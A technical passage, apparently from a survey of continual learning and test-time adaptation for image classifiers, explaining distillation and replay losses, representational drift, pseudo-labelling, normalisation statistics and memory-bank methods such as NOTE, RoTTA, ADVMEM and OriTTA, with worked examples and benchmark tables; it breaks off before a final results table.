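$$L = \ell(x,y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{old}}\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{old}}\,\|\,p) = \sum_i p_i^{\text{old}} \log\frac{p_i^{\text{old}}}{p_i}$$

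Here $p^{\text{old}}$ and $p$ are the recorded and current probabilities of the old classes, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are equal. If the probabilities for three classes move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the penalty is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 \approx 0.21$$

The gradient on each score is the current probability minus the old one, as in cross-entropy with the old probabilities in place of the label. Here it is (−0.3, 0.3, 0), so the next step raises the first score and lowers the second. The gradient is zero until the outputs change, so the penalty, like replay of a perfectly fitted image, corrects a change only after it has begun.

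Most versions divide the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses $T = 2$, which changes the old probabilities in the example to (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The penalty then gives more weight to how the network ranked the unlikely classes.

Because the softmax covers only the old classes, the penalty does not limit the scores of new ones. For example, an old image might have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three old classes. If training leaves those scores unchanged but gives a new class a score of 3, the penalty is zero, yet the network assigns the image to the new class. Output matching can therefore preserve the distinctions among old classes without removing recency bias.

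Learning without Forgetting (LwF) also checks the old outputs only on new images. As *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) points out, these may be a poor sample of what the older tasks contained, so the method works best when old and new tasks look alike. The two-weight model, which starts with outputs of 1 on the old image $A$ and 0.5 on the new image $B$, shows the difference this makes. Suppose the program trains on $B$ until the loss stops falling, with a squared penalty for departing from an old output:

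| Penalty | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −1 |
| Match the old output on B, weight 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Match the old output on B, weight 9 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Match the old output on A, any weight | 1 | −1 |

Matching on the new image protects $A$ only by preventing the model from learning $B$. Matching on the old image still lets the model learn $B$ eventually, because one set of weights fits both. A real network has separate outputs for old and new classes, so the old output and the new label conflict less directly, but they still compete for the same feature extractor. Li and Hoiem describe the same trade-off, in which a larger $\lambda$ favours the old tasks over the new one.

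LwF also needs more memory on a stream. The original method has the whole new group of images from the start, so it can record all the old network's outputs in advance. A program that receives one image at a time has to keep the old network instead, and needs a rule for when to copy it. A full ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take 45 megabytes at four bytes each, as much as almost 15,000 uncompressed CIFAR images. Yu and Chiu (2023), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Online Continual Learning via Contrasting Semantically Distinct Augmentations*, left distillation methods out of their comparison because of this extra memory.

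### Storing old outputs with the images

The method DER++, from *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), matches outputs on old images without keeping an old network. When an image enters the replay buffer, the program stores the network's class scores alongside it. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) gives the loss as

$$L = \ell(\text{new images}) + 0.5\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(z(x_i),\, z_i^{\text{stored}}\big) + 0.5\;\ell(\text{stored images})$$

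where MSE is the mean squared difference between current and stored scores. The last two terms use separate random draws from the buffer, so with one new image and ten stored images per draw, each step processes 21 images. The scores themselves take little space. For 100 classes they add 400 bytes to the 3,072 bytes of a CIFAR image.

The squared difference is stricter than the divergence. Adding 1 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the divergence is zero, but the squared difference is 1 for each score.

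Stored scores also contain information about classes other than the image's own. If the network gave a stored cat image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for car, matching those scores preserves some of what it learned about foxes, even if the buffer contains no fox. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* reports that reservoir sampling with a very small buffer weakens plain replay but not DER++. Such sampling can leave some classes without any stored image, and the paper conjectures that the stored scores make up for the missing classes.

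The stored scores can also be wrong. On a single pass, an image usually enters the buffer when the network has trained on few other examples of its class, and DER++ keeps the scores from that moment as a target. In the two-weight model, suppose the program stored $A$ when the output on $A$ was 0.4. With equal weight on the label and the stored output, the output on $A$ would settle at 0.7 instead of 1.

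This may be why DER++ gains so little from a larger buffer on streams. In *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on CIFAR-100 with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 stored images. Its accuracy was 22.8%, 25.9% and 25.7%, while plain replay's was 23.0%, 31.6% and 38.1%. A larger buffer also holds more immature targets, but they didn't isolate that cause.

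### Matching old features

A feature-matching loss compares the vectors that go into the classifier:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \lVert h(x) - h^{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2$$

A feature-matching loss also penalises changes that don't affect the answer. Suppose the weight vectors of two classes are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), and an image's feature moves from (1, 0) to (1, 3). The scores stay at 2 and −1, so an output-matching loss is zero, but the feature-matching loss is 9.

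Other versions compare more than the last feature. *Recent Advances of Continual Learning in Computer Vision* (2021) describes one that also penalizes changes in the network's attention, meaning the parts of an image that influence its answer. Another, called pooled outputs distillation, constrains intermediate layers as well as the final output.

For streams, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Domain Drift in Online Continual Learning*, store a feature with each buffered image and penalise the distance from it. The penalty is meant to stop training on a new group from moving any old group's features farther from their original position. Checking this exactly would require every earlier version of the network, so they use the stored features as a less demanding substitute.

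Even when old features stay in place, a new class can produce features that overlap with an old one's. Lyu and colleagues therefore also require a minimum distance between groups and add a contrastive loss that separates both classes and groups by angle. This contrastive loss is a main component of their method, while the feature-matching loss is optional.

Feature matching also assumes that the old features were worth keeping. Wei, Ye and colleagues argue in *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning* that a network trained in a single pass often learns shortcuts. If it first has to distinguish airplanes from cats, it may learn to tell blue sky from green grass. When birds and deer arrive, that feature no longer separates the classes, and a loss that preserves it makes the new classes harder to learn. Their heat maps show that networks trained with plain replay rely on the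 sky for both airplanes and birds.

### Preserving similarities between images

A loss on the relations between features allows more movement. Suppose the classifier's weight vectors are (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and training adds (0, 2) to every feature:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of a cat image | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Feature of a dog image | (1, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Distance between them | 1.41 | 1.41 |
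| Scores of the cat image (cat, dog) | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |

A loss that penalises changes in pairwise distance is zero here, but the fixed classifier now labels the cat as a dog. A classifier that picks the nearest class average would still label the cat correctly if the program recomputed the averages. With the old averages it would be wrong, because the cat's new feature is 2 away from the old cat average and only 1.41 from the old dog average.

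*Supervised Contrastive Replay* (2021), or SCR, avoids this problem by computing the class averages from the stored images at test time. It trains the network on new and stored images together with a contrastive loss, which for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(\cos(h_i,h_a)/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other images of the same class in the batch and $\tau$ is a temperature. SCR passes the features through a small extra network before computing the loss, and discards that network at test time. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, and an image has a cosine of 0.8 with one image of its own class and 0.2 with one of another class. The loss is about 0.002. If the other class drifts until its cosine is also 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. If all the features rotate together, it doesn't change.

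SCR compares features with labels rather than with a record of the past, so an undertrained teacher does not affect it. It also gives a useful gradient at batch size one, provided the step includes stored images. Yu and Chiu explain that SCR pairs each original image with a randomly altered copy, so a single new image always has a partner of its own class. They found that ordinary supervised contrastive learning, which uses two altered copies, did worse than SCR on early groups but better on later ones. They attribute this to the more varied features that the ordinary method learns.

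Dual-view consistency (DVC), a 2022 method by Gu and colleagues, also compares two altered views of the same image, alongside ordinary cross-entropy training with replay. Both views go through the current network, so the loss does not tie the network's outputs to its past outputs. Any protection against forgetting is therefore indirect, and may arise because features that survive cropping and recolouring are less likely to be shortcuts.

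### How well do these losses work on a single pass?

The November 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues includes three of these methods. On CIFAR-100, the final average accuracy was:

| Method | 100 stored images | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 9.0% | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| DER++ | 10.5% | 11.6% | 15.5% | 17.2% |
| SCR | 7.3% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| Replay with DVC | 10.6% | 12.9% | 16.8% | 19.7% |

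DER++ beats plain replay by 1.5 points with the smallest buffer but not with the largest, which fits both the conjecture about missing classes and the problem of immature targets. DVC beats plain replay by about two points at every buffer size. SCR does worse than plain replay at every size, by about a fifth with 100 or 200 stored images and by 8% with more. This may be partly because SCR cannot choose a class that has no stored image. If reservoir sampling fills 100 slots from 100 equally common classes, about 37 classes will have no stored image.

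Other comparisons rank the methods differently. All three studies below split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes and stored 1,000 images:

| | Lin and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Michel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | small ResNet-18 | full ResNet-18 | full ResNet-18 |
| Stored images per step | 10 | 64 | up to 64 |
| Plain replay | 17.6% | 9.9% | 23.0% |
| DER++ | 17.2% | 21.4% | 22.8% |
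| SCR | 16.2% | 26.5% | not tested |
| DVC | 19.7% | 20.3% | 18.7% |

Plain replay's results vary more than those of any other method. It did so poorly in Wei and colleagues' experiments that DER++ was more than twice as accurate. Michel and colleagues used a similar network and the same number of stored images per step, but DER++ had no lead over plain replay. They tuned the training settings for each method, whereas Wei and colleagues used each method's defaults. Wei and colleagues also gave every method the same basic image augmentations but let DER++, SCR and DVC keep their own extra ones, and augmentation alone can raise replay's accuracy considerably. The large gains in their table are therefore weak evidence that the consistency losses help.

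SCR's low score in the 2026 comparison probably has a different cause. With a contrastive loss, the network learns about a class from pairs of images in that class. Near the end of the stream, when the buffer covers 100 classes, a stored image has only a 9% chance of appearing with another image of its class if each update uses ten stored images, compared with 47% if it uses 64. With ten, the network mostly learns to match each old image with its own altered copy. Results on a device that can process only a few stored images per update should therefore be closer to 16% than to 26%.

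A contrastive loss can still help when added to a classifier. Lin and colleagues added one to DLER's two scores on Tiny ImageNet, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the buffer size. The gain with the smallest buffer was within the margin of error.

Removing the stored images works much less well. Wei and colleagues also tested PASS, which keeps prototypes of old classes and distils them without storing any images. PASS was designed for repeated passes over each group. On a single pass, it reached 33.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 7.5% on CIFAR-100, and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, the same as random guessing among 200 classes.

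### Following a slowly averaged copy

A network that has seen each image once is often a poor teacher. Michel and colleagues measured this using Guo and colleagues' replay method. After 20 passes over the first ten classes of CIFAR-100, a network classified 81.8% of their test images correctly, but after one pass it classified only 61.0% correctly. The single-pass figure fell to 51.6% with a harder set of first classes and rose to 72.1% with an easier set.

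They then divided CIFAR-100 into two halves and distilled from a copy of the network saved after training on the first. Plain replay with 5,000 stored images reached 49.0%, distillation from a single-pass teacher 50.7%, and distillation from a teacher that had made five passes 54.6%. Results varied by three to five points between runs, so the difference between the first two figures is within the normal variation.

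Momentum distillation avoids choosing a moment to save the teacher. After every step, the program moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the current network's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}$$

The network then trains on both the labels and the teacher's outputs, for new and stored images. Michel and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$, so the influence of any past state halves about every 69 steps. One group of ten CIFAR-100 classes takes 500 steps, with ten new images per step. By the end of a group, network states from before it began contribute less than 1% to the teacher's weights. The teacher therefore averages the network's recent states and cannot by itself preserve what the network learned several groups ago, which still has to come from replay.

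At batch size one, 69 steps would cover only 69 new images instead of 690. Keeping the same span would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.001. Michel and colleagues fitted a rule for the weight of the distillation loss,

$$\lambda = 4.5\,\log_{10}\alpha + 14.5$$

which gives 5.5 for their setting and 1.0 for the slower teacher. They fitted it with ten new images per step, so it might not hold for one.

The gains on CIFAR-100 were large:

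| Method | 1,000 stored images | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 23.0% | 31.6% | 38.1% |
| Plain replay, with predictions from an averaged copy | 30.0% | 37.9% | 46.8% |
| Replay with momentum distillation | 38.5% | 45.2% | 52.1% |

The middle row comes from a method that averages the weights but never uses the average as a teacher. Averaging alone accounts for about half of the gain. The rest comes at least partly from improvement in the current network itself, which reached 37.7% with 1,000 stored images when tested without the teacher. About three points of that came from comparing an original and an altered view of each image, since the network reached 34.8% with a single view.

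Adding the same loss raised the accuracy of DER++ from 22.8% to 32.1% and that of ER-ACE from 27.4% to 37.0%. The method doesn't need to know when the classes change. When the groups of classes overlapped gradually instead of switching at once, replay with momentum distillation still reached 38.4% accuracy. These results are from 2024, and Lin and colleagues' comparison does not include the method.

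The teacher's extra memory is easier to justify when the images are large. The teacher takes about 45 megabytes, while 5,000 CIFAR images take 15. Plain replay with 5,000 images reached 38.1%, almost the same as momentum distillation with 1,000 images, which used far more memory in total. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at full size, the teacher takes the space of about 300 images. Momentum distillation with 2,000 stored images reached 30.7%, while plain replay reached 19.1% with 2,000 and 29.7% with 5,000.

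The teacher also processes both views of every image. Since a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a prediction, these two extra predictions increase the total by about two thirds.

### What happens when old features are held in place?

Improved accuracy does not show whether the features needed to stay where they were. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested this directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes in 20 groups of five. After each group, they showed the network the same held-out images from the first group and recorded its features. They compared four ways of training, with ten independently initialised networks for each:

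- **Ordinary training** learned each new group but quickly lost the earlier ones.
- **Elastic weight consolidation**, with a very strong penalty on weight changes, left the features almost unchanged, and the network learned later groups poorly.
- **LwF** kept more of the old groups than ordinary training and still learned new ones. Its features drifted at an intermediate rate.
- **Replay** kept the old groups best, yet its features moved steadily farther from their original positions with every new group.

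Under replay, the features of individual images changed much more than the similarities between images. Si and Qin compared tables of the similarities between the first group's images at different times, using a measure that equals 1 when two tables match and ignores rotation and uniform stretching of the features. In the second to fourth of the network's four stages, the measure was 0.87 to 0.97 from one group to the next and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 more groups. Later stages drifted faster than earlier ones, except that the first stage's similarity table was unstable even between neighbouring groups.

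Si and Qin then added a penalty to replay that anchored the first group's features:

$$L = L_{\text{replay}} + \lambda_a \left\langle \frac{\lVert r(x) - r_1(x) \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert r_1 \rVert^2} \right\rangle$$

Here $r_1(x)$ is an image's activations recorded after the first group, $r(x)$ is its current activations, and the angle brackets denote an average over images and over the last two stages. As $\lambda_a$ increased, the features moved less and accuracy on the first group stayed about the same. Accuracy fell on new groups, measured as the network's best validation accuracy on each group while training on it. The anchor covered only five of the 100 classes, so anchoring every old class might reduce accuracy on new groups further.

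The penalty applies even when features move without changing their similarities to one another. If every feature rotates by a right angle, the similarity table stays the same, but the anchoring term rises from 0 to 2. Much of the drift under replay preserved similarities, so penalizing changes to the table instead of to individual features might interfere less with new learning. Si and Qin did not test this, but they note that their result does not rule out a form of anchoring that interferes less.

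Several conditions made the experiment easier than learning from a stream. At test time the network knew which group an image came from and chose among only five classes, so recency bias between groups could not lower its accuracy. In a class-incremental test, anchoring might help by keeping old features apart from new ones, or it might leave less room for the new classes. The network also trained for up to 60 passes over each group and stored 300 images per class, almost a quarter of the training set. The groups always came in the same order.

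The experiment also doesn't establish that drift helps a network learn. The anchor could have blocked useful weight changes that produce drift only as a by-product. Van der Veldt and colleagues view drift in general as this kind of by-product. They argue that replay permits drift because later layers can adjust as earlier ones change, but they see no obvious benefit to stability from the drift itself.

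### When is drift harmful?

Drift causes errors when the part of the system that uses the features does not change with them. Michel and colleagues' results suggest that this mismatch accounts for much of what plain replay loses. With 1,000 stored images, their plain-replay network scored 23.0% with its own classifier and 29.0% when they replaced the classifier with class averages of the stored images. Momentum distillation raised the score with class averages only from 29.0% to 31.5%, but raised the score with the network's own classifier from 23.0% to 38.5%. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from a better classifier, though averages of about ten images per class may understate how good the features are.

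How far features move is a poor guide to forgetting. Michel and colleagues also measured how far the features of stored images moved at each step. DVC had by far the least movement of the methods they tested, yet with 5,000 stored images its accuracy on old groups fell by an average of 32.5 points, compared with 16.7 for plain replay. Adding momentum distillation to OCM, another replay method, did not reduce movement, but accuracy on old groups rose by 14 points instead of falling by 5. The measure depends on the length of the features, so comparisons between methods are rough, but differences this large make it hard to treat drift as a substitute for testing old classes.

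Updating the classifier cannot repair every kind of drift. If cats and dogs had features of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and training moves both to (1, 1), no classifier can separate them, and the network has to relearn the distinction from stored images. A contrastive loss penalises this kind of drift but allows the features to rotate together.

A program that stores raw images can therefore let its features change, as long as it keeps training the classifier on those images or recomputes the class averages from them. A program that stores only features or class averages has to freeze the feature extractor, estimate the drift, or use a feature-matching loss, which slows learning.

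## What happens when the images come without labels?

The methods described so far train on correctly labeled images. In test-time adaptation, a deployed network has only its own predictions to learn from when it meets new conditions such as fog. Some of those predictions are wrong, and training on them as labels is an additional cause of forgetting.

### Training on the network's own predictions

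With pseudo-labels, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the most probable class $\hat y$ in place of the correct one:

$$L_{\text{pseudo}} = -\log p_{\hat y}$$

Entropy minimisation doesn't pick a label. It lowers the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes and zero when one class has all of the probability:

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

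Both losses make the network more confident in its current answer, but they weight images differently. With two classes, the gradient on the predicted class's score has these sizes:

| Probability of the predicted class | Pseudo-label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Pseudo-labels change the network most when it is least certain, which is also when it is most often wrong. Entropy minimisation changes it most when it is already fairly confident, so uncertain guesses do less harm than with pseudo-labels, but confident mistakes do more.

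The best-known entropy method is TENT, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It changes only the scale and offset that each normalisation layer applies to its outputs. These are a tiny fraction of a network's weights, but they apply to every image, so a bad update can affect every class.

### How one mistake leads to the next

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, and the stream contains two foggy photographs of dogs. The first has a cat score 0.4 higher than its dog score, so the network wrongly calls it a cat, with a probability of 0.6. The second has a cat score 0.3 lower than its dog score, so the network correctly calls it a dog.

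The program trains on the first photograph with the pseudo-label "cat". For simplicity, suppose it changes only the two classes' bias terms, with a large learning rate of 0.5. The cat bias rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the dog bias falls by 0.2. This raises every image's cat score by 0.4 relative to its dog score, so the second photograph's cat score is now 0.1 higher than its dog score. The network assigns it the pseudo-label "cat" too, and the next update raises the cat bias and lowers the dog bias again.

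With correct labels, the second photograph would have reversed the damage, but neither the pseudo-label loss nor the entropy loss penalizes it. Both losses reach their minimum of zero when the network collapses to assigning every image to "cat" with complete certainty.

Training on correct predictions can also do harm if the images arrive in long runs of one class. The network then develops the recency bias described earlier, and no labelled images of other classes arrive to balance it.

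Some methods, such as EATA (2022), train only on images whose predictions have low entropy. This removes many doubtful predictions, but confident mistakes still get through.

### Why one image gives poor normalisation statistics

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a layer's output. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly the image matches one learned pattern at each position. The layer computes

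$$\text{output} = \gamma\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $f$ is the channel's value at one position, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are its mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and offset, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the batch. After training, the network normally uses averages stored during training.

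Fog can shift a channel's values so far that the stored averages no longer fit, so many adaptation methods recompute them from the incoming batch. In a large, varied batch, the effects of individual images mostly average out and the effect of the fog remains, but with a single image the layer can't separate the effect of the fog from that of the image itself.

For example, suppose a channel responds to grass and has a stored mean of 2 and variance of 1. A photograph of a field has a mean of 3 in this channel. Normalising with the stored mean gives an average value of 1, which later layers can use as evidence that the image contains a lot of grass. Normalising with the image's own mean gives 0, as it would for a car park. The update removes the evidence of grass along with any effect of the weather. A batch of 64 frames from one field would have the same problem.

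Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, proposed a compromise. Their layer keeps the stored mean unless the image's mean differs from it by more than chance would explain, and then corrects only for the excess:

$$\mu_{\text{used}} = \mu_{\text{stored}} + \text{excess of } (\mu_{\text{image}} - \mu_{\text{stored}}) \text{ beyond } \pm\,\alpha\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{stored}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions in the channel, and $\alpha$ is set to 4. If the grass channel has 49 positions, the margin is 4 / 7 = 0.57. The field's mean is 1 above the stored mean of 2, which is 0.43 more than the margin, so the layer uses 2 + 0.43 = 2.43 as the mean. The average normalised value is then 0.57, so some of the evidence for grass survives. The variance gets a similar correction. But the network has to be trained with these layers from the start, so the method can't be added to a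 finished network.

Another option is to use a network that never normalises across images. Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each image, both in training and in use, so the network has already learned to work with single-image statistics. These methods avoid estimating statistics from a small batch, but they don't prevent the network from reinforcing its own mistakes.

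### Should a network carry its updates forward?

*On the Road to Online Adaptation for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2022) tested whether a network should keep what it learns from each image or start again from its original weights. In its benchmark, OASIS, the researchers trained a network on 25,000 labelled scenes from a computer game, then let it adapt to real driving images one at a time. They chose every method's settings using simulated drives rather than the real images.

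Five of the test streams came from ACDC. Each had between 150 and 340 images and passed through fog, night, rain and snow in varying order. Without adaptation, the network's average overlap score was 33.6%. The table gives the relative change from that score:

| What happens after each image | Pseudo-labels | Entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the original network | +2.9% | +4.9% |
| Carry the update forward | −11.7% | +2.7% |
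| Carry it forward and replay labelled source images | +2.8% | +5.8% |
| Carry it forward, but reset when predicted classes vanish | +8.2% | +7.3% |
| Carry it forward, but reset with access to the correct labels | +11.6% | +10.9% |

A network that resets for every image can't forget, but it can't build on earlier images either. Carrying the pseudo-label updates forward lowered the score from 33.6% to 29.7%. In one scene, the adapted network no longer marked any pavements, pedestrians or poles. If a car passes no pedestrians for a while, every update trains the network on other classes, and it may fail to recognise the next pedestrian.

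Source replay adds a few labelled images from the original training set to each step. It restored the pseudo-label method's performance to about that of restarting. The gain may have stopped there because the source images showed computer-game streets. These images can keep the network from forgetting the class "pedestrian", but they also readapt it to the look of the game. Source replay also requires storing the source images, which privacy rules may forbid in other applications.

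The reset rule needs only a copy of the original network. The program runs both networks on recent images and counts how many classes each one predicts:

$$\psi = \sum_{\text{recent images}} \big(\text{classes found by the original} - \text{classes found by the adapted network}\big)$$

If $\psi$ exceeds a threshold, the program restores the original weights. The tests used the current image and the one before it, with a threshold of 1. If the original network detects nine and ten classes in the two images and the adapted one detects eight in each, $\psi$ is 3 and the program resets. The rule can also undo an improvement. If the original network wrongly predicts a bus in a patch of fog and adaptation corrects this, the class count falls, which may trigger a reset.

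The last row of the table uses an oracle, which resets whenever the adapted network scores lower than the original. A real system couldn't do this because it requires the correct labels. The oracle's 11.6% gain suggests that better-timed resets could add roughly three percentage points of relative improvement to the 8.2% from counting classes.

Resets probably explain only part of the 8.2% gain. Another version, which updated only the normalisation statistics as a slow running average over the stream, gained 6.8% without training on any predictions. On streams recorded only at night, where the original score was 15.6%, it gained 23.7%, compared with 25.0% for pseudo-labels with resets. Training on pseudo-labels without resets lowered the night score by 41.2%. When the initial predictions are this poor, updating the statistics seems to be the safest way to improve the score, because it doesn't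 depend on the predictions being right.

### Balancing a memory without labels

Resets discard useful adaptation along with the damage. A memory bank balanced by predicted class could make them less necessary.

NOTE keeps 64 images in a memory, each with the class that the network predicted for it. When the memory is full and a new image arrives, NOTE checks whether the new image's predicted class is already the most common one in the memory.

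- If it isn't, the new image replaces a random image from the most common class.
- If it is, the program applies reservoir sampling within that class.

A car running NOTE could pass hundreds of other cars on a motorway without filling the memory with images of them. NOTE classifies images one at a time but trains only once every 64 images, on the whole memory, so its updates don't have a batch size of one.

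Gong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images. When images of the same class tended to arrive together, NOTE had an error of 21.1%, about 15 points lower than the best earlier method's. On shuffled images, NOTE's error was 17.6% and the best earlier method's was 17.8%, so most of NOTE's advantage came from handling the order of the images.

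NOTE gives old images of a class the same chance of survival as new ones, even if the weather has changed since. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, proposed a method called RoTTA that prefers recent and confident examples. Each class has an equal share of the memory, and within a class the program first discards the image with the highest score

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A/N}} + \frac{U}{\log C}$$

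where $A$ is the image's age, $N$ is the memory's capacity, $U$ is the entropy of the prediction and $C$ is the number of classes. A new image with 40% of the maximum entropy scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. An image whose age equals the memory's capacity, with 10% of the maximum entropy, scores 0.73 + 0.1 = 0.83, so the program discards the newer one. Age can add at most 0.5 to the score, while uncertainty can add 1. An old image about which the network was confident can therefore stay for a long time, and so can its pseudo-label if it was wrong.

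RoTTA reduces this risk by accounting for an image's age when training on it. It also trains the network to match a teacher's outputs, as in the momentum distillation described earlier, and slowly updates the network's normalisation statistics from the memory. When the conditions changed and images of the same class clustered together, its average error was 5.9 points lower than that of the best earlier method on CIFAR-10-C and 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-100-C.

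*BP-TTA* (2026) points out that RoTTA trains only on stored images, so its updates lag behind when conditions change often. BP-TTA instead starts from the incoming batch, removes surplus images of common classes, and adds stored images of rare ones. If images arrived one at a time, it would have nothing to remove, and nearly all of the batch would still be stored images.

### Memories on video

These methods make more errors on near-identical frames than on ordinary photographs that share a class. *ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) showed this by repeating images within each CIFAR-10-C batch to imitate a video clip. RoTTA's error rose from 27.6% to 66.8%, compared with 44.1% for a network that didn't adapt.

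They then built a test from more than 220,000 images of about 23,000 tracked objects in 21 classes, with artificial damage added. A batch usually held 64 frames of one object. RoTTA's error was 51.3% when the objects came in random order and 79.3% when objects of the same class came in long runs. The unadapted network's error was about 62% on a similar set of images, so RoTTA did better than no adaptation in random order but much worse with long runs.

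One possible cause is that RoTTA starts with an empty memory. If the first thousand frames show only boats and trains, the memory can't protect any other class. ADVMEM fills the memory before the stream begins. For each slot, it starts with random noise, picks a class, and changes the pixels by gradient descent until the network assigns the image to that class. The resulting images still look like noise to a person, and making them requires no training data.

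| Method, with a memory | Random order: empty start | Random order: ADVMEM | Long runs: empty start | Long runs: ADVMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 93.8% | 78.9% | 93.8% | 88.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 93.4% | 48.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| RoTTA | 51.3% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |

The figures are error rates, and random guessing would give about 95%. SHOT-IM rewards predictions that are confident on each image but varied across the batch. That loss makes little sense for a batch of 64 frames of one object, and the synthetic images supply the missing variety. When the images came in random order, the synthetic images cut SHOT-IM's error almost in half. In long runs, every method was still worse than no adaptation. Filling the memory with real training images lowered RoTTA's error in long runs only to 78.2%, so the synthetic images did better there.

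### Fixed targets for single images

In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (October 2026), Hwang, Oh and colleagues presented OriTTA, a method that updates the network after every image. It derives one fixed target point per class from the original classifier, rather than taking targets from the stream or from the network's changing outputs.

The classifier has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class. OriTTA subtracts the average weight vector $\bar w$, because that part raises all the scores equally and can't affect the answer. The rest gives a direction for each class:

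$$v_c = \frac{w_c - \bar w}{\lVert w_c - \bar w \rVert}, \qquad \mu_c = \omega + s\,v_c$$

The target $\mu_c$ lies at a distance $s$ from a central point $\omega$. The program chooses $\omega$ so that the class scores at that point are nearly equal and the point is close to the features of a set of synthetic images. The set has one image per class, made in much the same way as ADVMEM's. The distance $s$ is how far these images' features typically lie from $\omega$.

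For example, suppose two classes have weight vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting their average, (2, 1), gives the class directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If $\omega$ is (0, 2) and $s$ is 4, the targets are (4, 2) and (−4, 2). Now suppose fog changes the feature of an image from the first class to (1, 5). The second number adds the same amount to both classes' scores, so OriTTA ignores it and measures the distance to the target as 3, the difference between 4 and 1.

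OriTTA keeps the classifier fixed and trains only the scale and offset in the normalisation layers, without estimating new statistics. For each image, it predicts a class and checks whether the feature lies close enough to that class's direction and target. After an initial period, only about a fifth of the images that pass the direction test are near enough to the target to train on. One loss then moves the feature toward the direction of its predicted class and away from the others, and a second pulls it inward if it is too far from $\omega$.

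These losses protect only the classes that appear in the stream. For the rest, OriTTA keeps a memory of one image per predicted class. The memory starts with the synthetic images, and each new image with low enough entropy replaces the stored image of its predicted class. Every 30 images, the program takes up to 20 classes in turn and pulls their stored images toward their targets:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert \tilde h(m_c) - \mu_c\rVert^2$$

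Here $S$ is the set of selected classes, $m_c$ is the stored image for class $c$, $\tilde h(m_c)$ is the part of its current feature that affects the scores, and $r$ is the number of directions in that part. This loss matches features, but its target comes from the original classifier rather than from the image's earlier feature.

The stored label stays the same even if the network's prediction changes. Suppose the memory holds an image labelled "dog" and the network drifts until it classifies that image as a cat. With the stored label, the loss pulls the image back toward the "dog" target, whereas a new prediction would pull it toward the "cat" target and make the drift worse. The disadvantage is that a confidently mislabelled image keeps its wrong label until another image replaces it in the memory.

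The program also uses the memory to detect when the network is collapsing. Every 200 images, it reclassifies all the stored images. If more than a quarter fall into one class, and at least 1,000 images have passed since the last reset, it restores the original weights and the synthetic images. A long run of dogs doesn't trigger a reset, because the memory still holds only one dog. With ten classes, three stored images in one class are enough for a reset, but with 1,000 classes it takes more than 250, so the network could be damaged a good deal before it is reset.

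### How well does OriTTA prevent collapse?

Hwang and colleagues ran OriTTA and six other methods on ImageNet-C at the strongest level of damage, with 50,000 images for each of the 15 types of damage. In one setting, they reset the network to its original weights whenever the type changed. In the other, the network kept adapting through all 750,000 images, with no signal when the type changed. The table gives the average accuracy on shuffled images for both a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer with layer normalisation.

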